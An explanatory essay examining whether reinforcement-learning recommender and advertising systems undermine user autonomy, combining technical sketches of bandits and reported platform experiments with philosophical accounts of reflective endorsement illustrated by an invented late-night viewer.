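# Reflective endorsement and user autonomy under reinforcement-learning personalisation

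## What the question is and what kind of system raises it

A personalised system is software that uses data about each user to choose what that user sees or is told. Social media feeds, adverts, notifications and chat assistants all work this way to some degree. Many of these systems learn by trial and error, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning. The software shows something, records what the user does, and then shows more of whatever brought clicks or viewing time. The worry is that such software may get people to do things they would not approve of if they stopped to think, leaving them less in charge of their own lives.

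Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023) argue in *Taking the Person Seriously* that the speed and adaptability of reinforcement learning may undermine autonomy by encouraging behaviour that a user "would otherwise not reflectively endorse". A person reflectively endorses their own desire or action if they approve of it after thinking about it critically, or would approve if they did. Autonomy is governing oneself by acting on beliefs, values and motives that are in a relevant sense one's own.

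In a footnote, Greene and colleagues describe reflective endorsement as the ability to change one's beliefs, desires or actions in response to argument and deliberation. But the charge concerns whether the user would approve of particular behaviour. A person can keep that ability fully intact and still spend an evening watching clips, then disapprove of having done so the next morning. "Reflective endorsement" should therefore be read here as the user's approval.

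### The advert with the moving eyes

Their example is an advert that features a woman's face. Software adjusts her gaze in real time to influence where viewers look and click, and this raises the conversion rate, the share of viewers who do what the advertiser wants. People tend to look where a face is looking without deciding to, so a viewer may not know why they looked at the button.

The example is weak evidence and is best taken as an illustration of what such a system could do. Greene and colleagues do not name the advertiser or the algorithm, or say how large the gain was. Their source is the textbook *Computational Advertising* by Liu and Wang (2020), which they cite as "Liu and Chao", mistaking the second author's given name for his surname. The book is a survey of the trade for engineers and sales staff, not a report of an experiment. It covers reinforcement learning in one chapter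 and the optimisation of an advert's design, including click heat maps (pictures of where on a page people click), in another. It is therefore unclear whether a learning algorithm moved the eyes or designers did so after studying a heat map.

The parts of it are real, though. The Bauer College of Business at the University of Houston describes five field and laboratory experiments on gaze in advertising. In one, a company ran two versions of a Facebook advert, identical except that the model looked either at the viewer or away. People were more likely to click on the version with the averted gaze, and more likely to buy the product. So gaze direction alone can change what people do, but the two pictures were fixed and didn't adapt to individual viewers.

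Systems that choose adaptively among designs also exist. Sellers on e-commerce sites often make several versions of the same advert. *A Hybrid Bandit Model with Visual Priors for Creative Ranking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a system, developed partly at Alibaba, for picking the version with the highest click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click. If the versions differed in where the person pictured was looking, the system would do the same thing as the gaze advert, except that it would choose among existing images instead of redrawing the face on the spot.

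The effect on autonomy is less obvious than the example makes it seem. Greene and colleagues reason that the practice may reduce users' autonomy because the data come from nonconscious behaviour rather than deliberation, but this inference is hasty. Someone who follows the model's gaze to a pair of shoes, buys them, and later learns about the trick might be annoyed, or might shrug and say that they needed shoes. The behaviour had a nonconscious cause in both cases, but only the annoyed buyer's autonomy might have been reduced.

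### How a reinforcement learner works

The advert also illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. The state is whatever the system has on record when it chooses: the device, the time of day, the user's past clicks. The action is the choice it makes, here between eyes on the viewer and eyes on the product. The reward is a number the designers set the system to maximise, say 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and the system learns by changing the policy to get more reward. It receives a score only for the action it took, which doesn't show which action was correct.

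The simplest method keeps a running average $Q(a)$ of the reward from each action $a$. After the $n$th showing of a version, which earns reward $r$, the update is

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \frac{r - Q(a)}{n}.$$

Suppose each version has been shown 200 times, with 6 clicks for the averted gaze and 4 for the direct one. The estimated click rates are 3% and 2%. One more click on the direct version raises its estimate to about 2.5%. The calculation doesn't include why people clicked or whether they were glad they did.

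With numbers this small, the version that is behind could easily be the better one, and a system that only showed the leader would collect no more data on it. Showing the current leader is called exploitation, and showing something else to learn about it is called exploration. A common compromise is to pick a version at random a small fraction ε of the time and show the leader otherwise. With two versions and ε at 10%, the leader is shown 95% of the time, because half of the random picks also select it. Greene and colleagues describe Facebook's News Feed in these terms, with most users getting the items predicted to do best with them and a small subset getting apparently inferior items so that the system can learn more about what they respond to. Exploration is therefore a continuous experiment on users that no person needs to design.

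So far the system maximises the expected reward from one showing at a time. Engineers call this set-up a bandit, after the slot machine, or a contextual bandit if the choice also depends on the state. In a Markov decision process, each action also affects which state comes next, and the aim is to maximise the expected total reward over a whole sequence of $T$ interactions, $\mathbb{E}[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T]$.

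An invented example shows why this matters for the charge. A feed has ten slots to fill. Users watch video X half the time, and seeing it leaves them as they were. They watch video Y only 40% of the time, but anyone who has been shown Y watches whatever comes afterwards 70% of the time. Filling every slot with X yields 5 expected views. Opening with Y yields 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7. A bandit that compares the two opening videos picks X, and a learner that plans over the sequence picks Y, because the change in the user pays off later. Perhaps Y introduced people to a hobby. Perhaps it left them anxious and checking for more. The reward is 6.7 views either way. (A bandit can change its users as well, of course. It just gets no credit for doing so when it chooses.)

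The rewards in these examples are all implicit feedback, which is behaviour, usually clicks, pauses and scrolling, that the system records as evidence of preference although the user did not necessarily mean it as a judgement. Ratings and survey answers are explicit feedback, which the user does mean as a judgement. In *Beyond Our Behavior*, Greene and Shmueli (2020) recast this distinction as one between nonconscious behaviour and conscious action, and treat the difference as morally important. The distinction is less clear in practice, because many clicks are deliberate.

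A first-order desire is a desire for a thing or an action, such as watching another clip. A second-order desire is about which first-order desires to have or act on, such as wishing not to want another clip. Greene and colleagues, drawing on the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard, hold that people are autonomous only if they consciously identify with a set of values and those values motivate their actions because the values pass a test of higher-order endorsement. On that view, a system that feeds the desire for another clip, but gets no information about the wish not to want it, may pull a person away from the self they identify with. Other theories of autonomy require less, or something different.

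### From asking people to steering them

Greene and colleagues place the charge within a short history of personalisation, which they divide into five stages. In the first, programmers turned experts' knowledge into fixed rules. In the second, designers asked people what they liked, through ratings, surveys and written comments. In the third, as technology companies adopted business models that depended on advertising, designers came to rely mainly on records of clicks, scrolls and dwell time (how long a person stays on an item). The paper calls the last two stages control. In the fourth, reinforcement learning adapts what people see to meet business goals, and in the fifth it does so using deep neural networks, whose workings even their builders find hard to explain. Along the way, designers also adopted persuasive technology, which builds psychological techniques for changing behaviour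 into software.

The stages overlap. New methods build on older ones, as Greene and colleagues note, and a single method can last through several stages. Their history presents collaborative filtering, which recommends to a user what similar users have liked or bought, as a technique that learns from ratings. Three years earlier, Greene and Shmueli had described it as relying mainly on implicit data, because recording behaviour spares users the work of rating things and is easy to automate on a large scale. The main change over this history, then, is that the user's own judgement disappears from the data. A rating gave the user's judgement directly, even if it was hasty, whereas a system that uses dwell time has to infer it. For example, Greene and colleagues mention a convention in web search that counts a click as "satisfied" if the person stays on the page for more than 30 seconds.

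In engineering, "control" means choosing inputs that push a measured output towards a target, while in moral philosophy, controlling a person means putting one's own will in place of theirs. Greene and colleagues move from the first sense to the second with little argument, and say that such control conflicts with Kant's idea of persons as self-governing. They may be right, but a platform can control average watch time in the engineering sense by raising it a fraction of a percent across millions of people, nearly all of whom behave just as they would have anyway.

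### Who uses it now

According to Greene and colleagues, Facebook, Instagram, Spotify, Amazon, Pinterest and TikTok all use a kind of reinforcement learning that learns directly from interactions with users, without a prior model of how users behave. The papers they cite for this date from 2018 to 2020, and feeds change quickly. More recent work confirms that very large platforms use reinforcement learning, but does not confirm it for all six.

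The clearest case is Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the video apps Kuaishou and Kwai. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system that ran on Kwai's live-streaming feed from July to October 2024, with the aim of raising revenue and with more than 20 million users in the treatment group. In November and December the company tested it on the Kuaishou short-video feed, again on a fifth of users. Average watch time rose by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The paper equates a retention gain of that size with millions of additional active users, which seems too high, since even one million would require a base of nearly five billion.

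*RecoMind* (2025) reports much larger effects, and its comparison bears more directly on the charge. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, it compared a reinforcement learning policy with a greedy policy that looked only one step ahead. The reinforcement learning policy produced 8.85% more videos watched and 15.81% more "long watches", which are views of at least ten seconds. So planning over a sequence can noticeably change how much people watch. However, the sequence was a single session, not months, and the policy chose only among candidates that an older kind of retrieval system had already selected. These figures also measure viewing, although the paper's title refers to "user satisfaction".

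Pinterest, which is on the 2023 list, is harder to classify. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test on the site's related-items feed, with around 12 million users in each group. The system models whether people come back to things they have saved, and it raised clicks on such return visits by 0.95% to 1.42%. This looks more like prediction than reinforcement learning, because the system estimates how likely each item is to bring the user back and ranks items accordingly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), also from Pinterest, states that predicting the user's next action is not enough and that the platform has to optimise for longer-term engagement and retention. It mentions reinforcement learning as one approach in recent work. Its own contribution is a set of "downstream rewards", signals that are more plentiful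 and arrive sooner than retention data, including "rabbit hole" sequences in which a user goes from one item to the next. The company's tests found significant gains in engagement and retention.

Pure prediction is still common elsewhere. Many recent recommenders use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next item a user will click or buy from the sequence so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. Greene and colleagues class this as supervised learning, in which a model learns from recorded examples what came next. But the Pinterest work shows that this label may reveal little about which items a system favours. A predictor trained to estimate whether an item will bring the user back next week can favour much the same items as a reinforcement learner rewarded for retention. When judging a real system, it is more useful to know what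 number it maximises, how far ahead it counts outcomes, and whether it keeps learning from the people who see its recommendations.

Developers typically train chat assistants with reinforcement learning before release, using a reward from a second model trained on people's rankings of sample answers. This process involves no personalisation unless the developer goes on to train the assistant on its own users' reactions.

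### What a judge has to settle

The figures above show that people watched more, clicked more or came back more often, but they don't measure endorsement. A defender of these systems could argue that people do more of what they enjoy. Getting from the figures to the charge against these systems takes several steps, and someone could accept some of them and reject others. For example, a user's nightly viewing might rise from half an hour to an hour after a feed switches to reinforcement learning.

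1. What would count as her endorsing the extra half hour? Her opinion at midnight may differ from her opinion at breakfast, and both may differ from what she would think if she knew how the feed worked.
2. What do the recorded signals show about her? An hour of watch time is compatible with delight, and also with being too tired to put the phone down.
3. How much of the change did the system cause? She may have changed jobs, or the videos may have got better. Only behaviour that would not have occurred, or would have occurred less, without the system counts as induced. If the system merely foresaw what she was going to do anyway, the charge fails at this point whatever she thinks of her evenings.
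4. What does she in fact endorse? Somebody has to ask her, or find a stand-in for asking that is better than watch time.
5. What follows for her autonomy? People do things they don't endorse all the time, with no algorithm in sight, and we don't usually conclude that they have stopped governing themselves. So a finding that the feed induced half an hour she regrets still needs an argument to connect it to autonomy. The opposite case is harder. If a year of the feed has changed what she values, she may endorse the whole hour sincerely, and it is then unclear how much her endorsement can vouch for.

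The order matters because each answer limits what the next can establish. For instance, a survey of regret is of little use until someone decides whose regret counts and when it counts.

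## Choosing a standard of reflective endorsement

Whether a user endorses an extra half hour of viewing depends on what endorsing means, and philosophers disagree about that. An invented case helps show where they disagree. Nora, a nurse whose shift starts at eight the next morning, opens a short-video app in bed at eleven on a weeknight. She intends to watch for ten minutes but is still watching at two. At around one she notices the time, thinks she has been sensible all week, and is glad to be giving in for once, but at breakfast she thinks staying up was stupid.

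If someone asked her on a quiet Sunday what is important in her life, she would rank sleep and her patients well above the videos, although she enjoys the videos. Last month she resolved to put her phone away by midnight before a shift. She gave up smoking two years ago, so she can change her habits when she tries.

### Three things the phrase can mean

People use "reflective endorsement" to mean the ability to step back from a desire, assess it and change course, the act of approving of the desire after doing so, or the hypothetical approval a person would give if she stepped back, whether or not she ever does. Nora has the ability all night. She hastily approves of her desire at one o'clock and disapproves of it at breakfast. Nobody knows whether she would have approved at one o'clock if she had considered it properly.

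Greene and colleagues define reflective endorsement as an ability, citing Hilary Kornblith, a philosopher who thinks reflection is overrated. But their criticism concerns approval, and its force depends on whether they mean approval the user actually gives or approval the user would give on reflection. In a table of dangers, they warn of algorithms that modify behaviour "without explicit consent or reflective endorsement". The pairing with consent suggests actual approval. On that reading, the criticism is nearly always true but not very damaging, because people rarely stop to approve of individual clips, just as they rarely stop to approve of individual chapters of a novel.

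The claim that a user "would" not endorse a behaviour depends on hypothetical rather than actual approval. It is a more serious charge, because it implies that the user has grounds for complaint. It is also harder to prove, because someone has to work out what the user would think under conditions that never occurred.

The ability still matters when something damages it. *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a survey of work on autonomy, gives the example of brainwashing, which interferes with the victim's ability to evaluate their own desires critically. Greene and colleagues make a claim of this sort when they say that fast-adapting algorithms may limit users' chances to exercise and develop skills such as checking whether a source is reliable. If they do, one could object to the feed without knowing what any user approves of. But this objection differs from the one about Nora's night and would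 need different evidence, such as a finding that heavy users get worse at judging sources.

### Wanting to want another clip

The best-known standard comes from Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), reprinted in Gary Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will, which is stronger than wanting to have that desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand them. He does not want to take it, so he wants the craving but does not want it to be his will.

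Frankfurt then compares addicts who all have the same physical addiction. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. He takes the drug anyway, and can meaningfully complain that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton has no view about which of his desires should move him. He may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants this craving to move him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, because he would take the drug whichever desire he wanted to act on. But he still takes it "of his own free will", since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

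All of these people could be awake with their phones at two in the morning. One is angry with herself for swiping, one swipes without reflecting on it, and one enjoys it. Nora at one o'clock is closest to the willing addict, except that she could probably stop. She wants the next clip and is glad to be moved by that desire. So by the 1971 standard she endorses what she is doing, and her disapproval at breakfast comes too late to change that.

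This standard of reflective endorsement requires surprisingly little reflection, and Nora's "for once" is enough to meet it. Frankfurt allows in a footnote that people may form their second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. He also thinks that some people act on the desires they want to act on without any forethought or struggle.

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin stopped requiring that a person identify with the desire behind each action. He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. The encyclopedia entry *Autonomy, ethical* gives a similar definition that includes the capacity to act on the desires one endorses. Dworkin also thought that autonomy describes how someone lives over long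 periods, so a single night is poor evidence either way. Nora gave up smoking and could delete the app tomorrow, so she meets this standard. If she had deleted the app four times this year and reinstalled it within a week each time, there would be more reason to doubt that she does.

### Values, reasons and plans

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson argues that the important difference is between desiring something and valuing it. He describes a woman with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. She gives drowning the child no value at all, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they want, but less than the strength of their desire would suggest, as Nora does with the videos.

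Watson calls the considerations behind a person's all-things-considered judgements her valuational system, and the considerations that move her to act her motivational system. A free agent is able to translate her values into action. Her values, on his account, are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making for a good and defensible life. On a Sunday Nora puts sleep first. By this standard, then, she does not endorse the night. (Whether she was also unfree is a further question, as he would require an argument that she was *unable* to do what she valued more.)

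Watson points out that some desires colour a person's judgement for as long as they last. The person is inclined to call the thing she desires worthwhile only while she desires it, and in a cool moment she regrets having been under the desire's influence. This seems to describe a lot of late-night scrolling, and it may explain the user's gladness at one o'clock.

Watson's view leaves room for simple pleasures. He notes that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. Someone who had never been hungry, for example, could not fully understand the point of dinner. A person can value an hour of silly videos in the same way, and the standard does not count the hour as worse for being idle.

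Watson also denies that guilt is a reliable sign of what someone values. A person who grew up believing that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage they see no reason to continue. He treats such an attitude as a product of upbringing, which can be as independent of the person's own judgement as hunger is. If Nora's disgust at breakfast comes only from what she has read about screen time, it may reflect her values no better than the craving did. Her regret the next morning is therefore only some evidence of what she values.

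Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from the fact that people can be aware of their own desires. She gave the work as lectures and expanded it into a book in 1996. Someone who notices a powerful impulse can step back and ask whether it is really a reason to act. On her account, it is a reason if and only if that person could adopt the maxim of acting on it as a law for themselves. A maxim combines an act with its purpose.

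Korsgaard admits that this test alone does not settle much, because people could adopt very different laws. One person might treat every passing desire as a reason, and another might consider only the interests of her whole life. Practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself", decides between them. Nora values herself as a nurse. Under that description, she could not accept the principle "I will stay up until two before a shift because the next clip might be funny", since exhausted nurses make mistakes. She might well accept "I will stay up until two because my sister is in labour and keeps sending me videos", although the recorded behaviour could look much the same in both cases.

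Nora's actual night fails the test, but a defender of the feed could cite a footnote to the lectures in which Korsgaard argues that no person can really be a wanton. Anyone who acts on the desire of the moment, she argues, must be treating it as a reason, and commitment to that principle already counts as a second-order volition. In this thin sense Nora endorses every swipe. However, this sense can't help to judge the charge, because it counts everything anyone does on purpose as endorsed.

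Korsgaard's distinction between the power and the authority of reflection is more useful. People often fail to do what they have concluded they should do, so reflection has limited power over them. But they still believe they ought to have done it, and punish themselves with guilt and regret. On this view, Nora's considered verdict can have authority over the night even though it had no effect at the time.

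Korsgaard also uses "Reflective Endorsement" as the name of a family of moral theories, which she finds in David Hume and Bernard Williams. In these theories, the test is whether our moral dispositions are good for us. She thinks that particular motives need testing as well as general dispositions. This distinction between dispositions and motives applies to apps too. Nora may be happy to have a taste for silly videos and still reject acting on it before a shift, and a survey question about whether she is glad to have the app would only pick up the first attitude.

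Michael Bratman's view, set out mainly in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), rests on the fact that people make plans and keep to them. Some plans are general policies, including policies about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do, which he calls self-governing policies. Nora's midnight rule is roughly a policy of not counting the wish for another clip as a reason to stay awake before work. Bratman thinks such policies establish what a person endorses because they organise her life over months and years, provided that her other policies do not conflict with them. Nora broke hers, so by this standard she did not endorse the night. If the rule had lapsed within a week, as resolutions often do, she would have had no policy to break, and it would be unclear whether she endorsed the night by Bratman's standard.

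| Standard | What decides the matter | Nora's night | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt (in 1971) | Whether she wants this desire to be the one that moves her | Endorsed | Fighting the urge at one o'clock |
| Dworkin | Whether she is able to assess and revise her desires | Autonomous, whatever she thinks of the night | Trying to stop and failing, again and again |
| Watson | How she ranks the activity when she is calm and honest with herself | Not endorsed | Ranking such nights above sleep on a Sunday |
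| Korsgaard | Whether her reason for watching survives reflection, given who she takes herself to be | Not endorsed | A better reason for staying up, or a different practical identity |
| Bratman | Whether the desire fits her standing policies | Not endorsed | Dropping the midnight rule after thinking it over |

Much of the disagreement is about when Nora's own view should decide the question. Frankfurt's 1971 standard uses her view at one o'clock, and Watson's uses her view on a Sunday. Both standards are compatible with her being sincere at both times.

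### Why the higher desire should win

The most important objection to Frankfurt is Watson's: a second-order volition is just another desire. Nora wants the clip and wants to sleep. She may also want both to be someone who lets go occasionally and to be someone with discipline. The last two desires give her more to choose between, and it is unclear why they should represent what she really wants when the first two do not. She might care as little about which of them wins as a wanton cares about which first-order desire wins.

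The regress objection is that if we answer that she has a third-order desire in favour of one of them, the same question arises about that desire, and so on without end.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971, replying that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question remains. Watson found this reply either lame or self-defeating. If the decisive commitment is what settles the question, the orders of desire aren't needed, and a person could simply commit herself to a course of action. He thinks people usually do this anyway, asking which course is most worth pursuing and rarely which of their desires they would like to be effective. At one o'clock Nora would more naturally ask "Should I go to sleep?" than "Do I want my wish to sleep to be my will?"

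Frankfurt returned to the problem in several later essays. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone adding a column of figures can stop checking once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer, and stopping there isn't arbitrary. In the same way, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind.

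This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, and it may also reverse the verdict on Nora. If she doesn't think any further at one o'clock partly because she suspects that more thought would send her to sleep, then she approves with a reservation. Frankfurt could deny on his 1987 account that her endorsement is wholehearted, although he would have accepted it on his 1971 account.

In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt relied instead on satisfaction, which he defined as having no inclination to change one's condition. Satisfaction is an absence of restlessness rather than a further attitude, so it needs no higher-order endorsement and no regress starts. But people can also lack any inclination to change because they are worn out. Frankfurt's requirement that satisfaction come from some appreciation of one's own state excludes mere inattention, but it doesn't clearly rule out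 a viewer at a quarter to two who knows exactly what state she is in and is too tired to want to change it.

The other standards stop the regress in different ways. Watson argues that no one can step outside all her values at once, because she can reject one set of values only from the standpoint of another. This gives values a connection to the person that a stray second-order desire lacks, although he accepts that someone's values may conflict irresolvably. Bratman holds that a policy gets its authority from its role in organising a person's life, whatever its place in a ranking of desires. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Frankfurt and Bratman as structural theorists, and Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele as procedural ones, and treats the two approaches as different responses to the regress. Roughly, structural theories require a person's attitudes to be arranged in the right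 way, and procedural theories require them to have been formed in the right way.

Korsgaard's answer depends on the claim that a person who has stepped back from a desire cannot go forward without a reason. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, when it could only observe what the unreflective self does. Korsgaard can plausibly reply that most actions need a decision, since someone who can't decide whether to leave the house stays in it. This reply is less convincing when an app plays the next video automatically, because Nora could step back, fail to reach any view, and still watch for another hour.

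None of these answers shows that higher-order desires are special because they are higher. The sum-checking comparison gives a more useful reason to prefer one of a person's verdicts to another: the person would still hold it after more thought. That supports the hypothetical approval over the act, at least where the act was as quick as Nora's.

Even so, a verdict that would survive more thought may have a suspect origin. In his 1982 introduction to the anthology, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel in which the state conditions people to like their lives, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. He concedes that the problem affects his own theory as well as Frankfurt's. Christman responded by adding a condition on the history of the desire.

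### Whether reflection deserves this trust

Kornblith's criticism goes further than the regress. He developed it in a paper, *What Reflective Endorsement Cannot Do* (2010), and a book, *On Reflection* (2012). Tweedt (2015), in *Hilary Kornblith, On Reflection*, explains that Kornblith finds the same pattern in several parts of philosophy. Philosophers see a defect in ordinary beliefs or desires and call on reflection to repair it. They worry, for example, that a desire may be alien to the person who has it. But reflection produces more beliefs and desires, which can have the same defect. Shah and Vavova (2014), reviewing the book in *Kornblith, Hilary. On Reflection*, quote his point that mental states, including those people reach by reflecting, "are not automatically self-legitimizing".

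Kornblith concludes that higher-order endorsement is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. According to Tweedt's summary, he points to people with mental disorders who endorse desires that are destroying them, and to people who misunderstand their own motives and so endorse the wrong desire. He also objects to Korsgaard's view on the grounds that the standards someone applies in reflecting may be bad.

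Kornblith also draws on psychology. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers compared pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, reports that they chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the knit and the workmanship. They did not know that position had influenced them, and the reasons they sincerely gave had little to do with their choice. Kornblith worries that reflection often works like this, making people more confident in a judgement without improving it.

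Nora might do the same. If asked why she likes the app, she could say that the videos are funny, even though she keeps watching because the next one starts before she has thought about stopping. She would then be endorsing a motive she didn't have.

However, the experiment shows that people are bad at identifying the *causes* of what they do, and Nora can disapprove of how she spent the night without knowing the cause. She knows that she was awake until two and is now tired. Chudnoff (2015), in *On Reflection, by Hilary Kornblith*, makes a related point about beliefs. At most, he argues, the studies show that introspection misleads people about their reasons, and reflection does not have to rely on introspection alone. An outside observer could tell Nora about the automatic playback, and she could take it into account.

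Ambardekar goes further and argues that reflection doesn't require introspection. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict without examining her own state of mind. Similarly, Nora can ask whether three hours of videos are a good enough reason to arrive at work exhausted. She can answer by thinking about sleep and her patients, even if she doesn't understand her own motives.

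A harder requirement is that reflection should change people's minds for the better. Ambardekar accepts this requirement, but thinks Kornblith's evidence concerns people who reflect alone. People also reflect together, by asking each other for reasons and answering objections, and the evidence does not show that this fails too. Nora's partner might remind her that she said "for once" on Monday as well. But Ambardekar defends reflection as a way of reaching true beliefs, and does not try to prove that it is reliable overall. It is less clear what it would mean to get a desire right, and a partner who corrects Nora's memory may also talk her into his own values. Conversation seems most helpful with the facts her approval depends on, such as how often this happens and how she behaves the next day.

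Shah and Vavova reply instead that Kornblith treats reflection as a kind of observation. Someone who asks "What do I believe?" can report the answer wrongly, but someone who asks "What should I believe?" normally makes up her mind by answering, so there is no separate fact for her to misreport. This reply works better for beliefs and intentions than for cravings. Nora can settle what she intends by deciding at breakfast to stop at midnight, but her desire for another clip will return in the evening. The reply also implies that endorsement is hard to measure, because a question that makes Nora reflect may create the approval or disapproval it was meant to record.

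Chudnoff's most important contribution is a way to avoid the regress. He distinguishes reflective scrutiny, the process of checking one's mental states, from reflective standing. A belief has reflective standing if the person has good reason to think that she holds it for good reasons, even if she never considers the matter. Someone who believes there is a hand in front of her because she can see it meets this condition without thinking about her own beliefs. The regress doesn't start because reflective standing doesn't require a second-order belief that would itself need scrutiny.

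He works this out for beliefs and suggests that the distinction also matters for freedom and norms of action. In Nora's case, a pleasant half hour after work can meet a standard of endorsement although she never reflected on it. This is a considerable advantage in judging software, because people reflect on little of what they do with it. Hypothetical approval depends on whether Nora would approve, which is a question about her psychology, while reflective standing depends on whether she has good reason to approve. Someone else may think they can judge that better than she can, so a regulator who relied on reflective standing alone could overrule users who had thought carefully and liked their evenings as they were.

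Kornblith's argument may also seem to undermine itself. Tweedt observes that *On Reflection* is an exercise in second-order reflection, so a reader whom it persuades has apparently improved her beliefs by reflecting. Shah and Vavova, who criticise Kornblith elsewhere, think this objection confuses two meanings of "reflection". Kornblith distrusts first-personal thinking about one's own mental states, and a reader can assess his experiments and arguments without it. They seem right. His criticism remains a warning about introspection, but it is much weaker against standards that let people use outside evidence about themselves.

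Kornblith replaces endorsement with responsiveness to reasons. Nora would presumably have put the phone down for a smoke alarm, but a better test of how much control she had is whether she would have put it down for an ordinary reason, such as a message asking her to start work an hour earlier. An observer could find this out without asking her to approve of anything. But she might respond to every such reason and still wish that she spent her nights differently, so responsiveness cannot replace endorsement as the standard where the complaint is that users would disown what they do.

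### Which standard suits a user of software

Frankfurt's original standard is attractive because it doesn't let anyone overrule the user in the name of her better self. It also identifies the people with the clearest complaint, those who are trying to stop while they scroll. But it relies on the user's attitude during use, when the product has the most influence over her, so a feed that reliably put people in Nora's one o'clock mood would meet the standard.

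Dworkin's capacity standard suits designers and regulators, who must write one set of rules for millions of people with different values. They can check whether users are able to see what the system is doing, change its settings and leave, without judging how anyone should spend their time. But a platform could pass this check even if most of its users, all of them capable of reflecting, regularly spent hours on it that they would disown. So capacity can't be the standard for the charge that Greene and colleagues make, although it fits their separate worry about users' reflective skills.

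Korsgaard gives the fullest account of why disapproval should matter, and her attention to maxims explains how identical viewing records can deserve different verdicts. But applying her test requires knowing why a person watched and what that person values herself as. Nora can find this out about herself, perhaps with a therapist's help, but a platform can't learn it from a record of her swipes.

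Bratman's policies leave more evidence, because people set time limits, mute notifications, delete apps and announce rules to their families. These are the user's own decisions, so holding a system to them is not paternalistic. But many users have no policy about most of what they do on a phone, and the lack of one doesn't mean they approve. Some also keep a limit they no longer care about and dismiss it every night without regret.

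Watson's standard fits the charge best. It leaves room for idle pleasure, doesn't require people to have views about their own desires, and counts a person's answer only if she is calm and not deceiving herself. The objections suggest that whoever asks Nora should also do so away from the app, tell her how the feed works and how late she has been staying up, and let her talk it over. They should try to find out whether her disapproval is a judgement or a reflex of guilt. Her midnight rule is good evidence of what she values, but she may revise it.

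They should also ask her more than once. If she gives different answers on Sunday and Wednesday after thinking equally hard both times, she neither endorses nor rejects those nights, and nobody can base the criticism of the feed on her disapproval.

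## What implicit feedback shows about a user

Nora's app records every clip that played between eleven and two, how long she stayed on each one, and which ones she skipped or watched twice. It doesn't record her midnight rule, her gladness at one o'clock or her disgust at breakfast, so the system can learn what she wants only from how she used the app.

Greene and Shmueli think swipes are poor evidence of what a user reflectively endorses. They call the nonconscious behaviour behind implicit feedback "organismic" and the conscious action behind explicit feedback "reflective", though they admit the line between them is often unclear. The contrast comes from Frankfurt, who distinguished what an agent does from what merely happens to him.

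### Blinks, winks and mouse movements

Greene and colleagues compare implicit feedback to a blink and explicit feedback to a wink. The eyelid may move in the same way, but only the wink is intentional. They argue that implicit data mostly come from "subpersonal" behaviour, which some mechanism inside a person produces, rather than the person as a whole. The phrase "mindless scrolling" suggests that many users would agree.

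Greene and colleagues also borrow a distinction between wanting and liking from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. Wanting, in his sense, is the pull of a reward, and liking is the pleasure of having it. A person can want something without liking it, as when someone keeps reaching for a snack they stopped enjoying a while ago. They suggest that implicit data reveal more about wants that come from the brain's primitive reward systems than about what people, as persons, like.

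This idea is useful but doesn't fit the rest of their argument very well. Berridge's liking is a pleasure reaction that need not involve reflection, and researchers often infer it from the facial expressions of infants and animals. So liking seems to belong in the same category as the blinks. Nora likes the videos in this sense and still ranks them below sleep. Evidence that she liked a clip would be better than evidence that she couldn't resist it, but neither would show that she endorsed staying up.

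Mouse movements are the clearest example of data that people don't know they are giving. Greene and Shmueli describe a patent for an invention that analyses the distinctive paths people trace with a mouse and correlates them with demographic characteristics. A web server could then prepare the next page in whatever form the viewer has "nonconsciously selected". People rarely decide what route the pointer should take between two links, so if the invention works, it gives the site information that visitors don't know about themselves and can't easily withhold. But a patent doesn't show that an invention works. A visitor might also be happy with the result, for example if the site detected that he was struggling with dense text and gave him a diagram.

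Greene and Shmueli's comparison of two web searches is less successful. One person asks how to get a six-pack in 30 days, and another asks how to help end human suffering. Search engines would class both as requests for information, and Greene and Shmueli object that the second search is inherently more meaningful. It may be, but both people typed their question on purpose. Their goals differ in worth, and someone can want a six-pack after a good deal of reflection.

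Greene and Shmueli also concede that observation alone may not reveal whether a movement was a conscious action. They cite research suggesting that people who pursue a goal without knowing it can still show the usual signs of motivation, such as persisting and resuming after an interruption. This concession counts equally against platforms that treat every click as a choice and critics who treat every click as a reflex.

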